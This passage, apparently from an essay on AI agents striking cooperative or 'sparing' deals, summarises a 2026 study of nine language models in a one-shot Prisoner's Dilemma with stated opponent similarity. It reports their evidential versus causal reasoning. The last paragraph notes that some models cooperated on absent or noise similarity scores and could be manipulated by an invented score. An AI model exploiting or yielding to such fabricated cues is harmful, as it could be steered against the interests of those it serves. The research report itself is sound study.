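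The other test concerns whether models reason evidentially, as an AI would have to in order to trade with a distant partner. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. They told each model how similar the other player was to it, from 0 to 100 per cent, and took ten answers for each decision.

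When given no information about similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six of the nine models always defected at 0 per cent similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent, and always cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, while Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 per cent of answers at 80 per cent similarity but fell back to zero as the score rose further. In their written reasoning, some models calculated expected value evidentially, using the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. GPT tended to treat the other player's decision as fixed, as a causal reasoner would.

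The models also adjusted fairly predictably when Kundu and colleagues changed the payoffs. This matters for sparing deals because a benefit 1,000 times as large as the sacrifice would justify acting on a much weaker connection than 60 per cent similarity. Cooperation was harder to achieve with more than two players, which is less encouraging for an insurance agreement between many civilisations.

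Some models also responded to worthless information. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, and Gemini and Claude responded to scores that were pure noise. A stranger might therefore be able to get something from such a model by inventing a similarity score, without promising an enormous reward.
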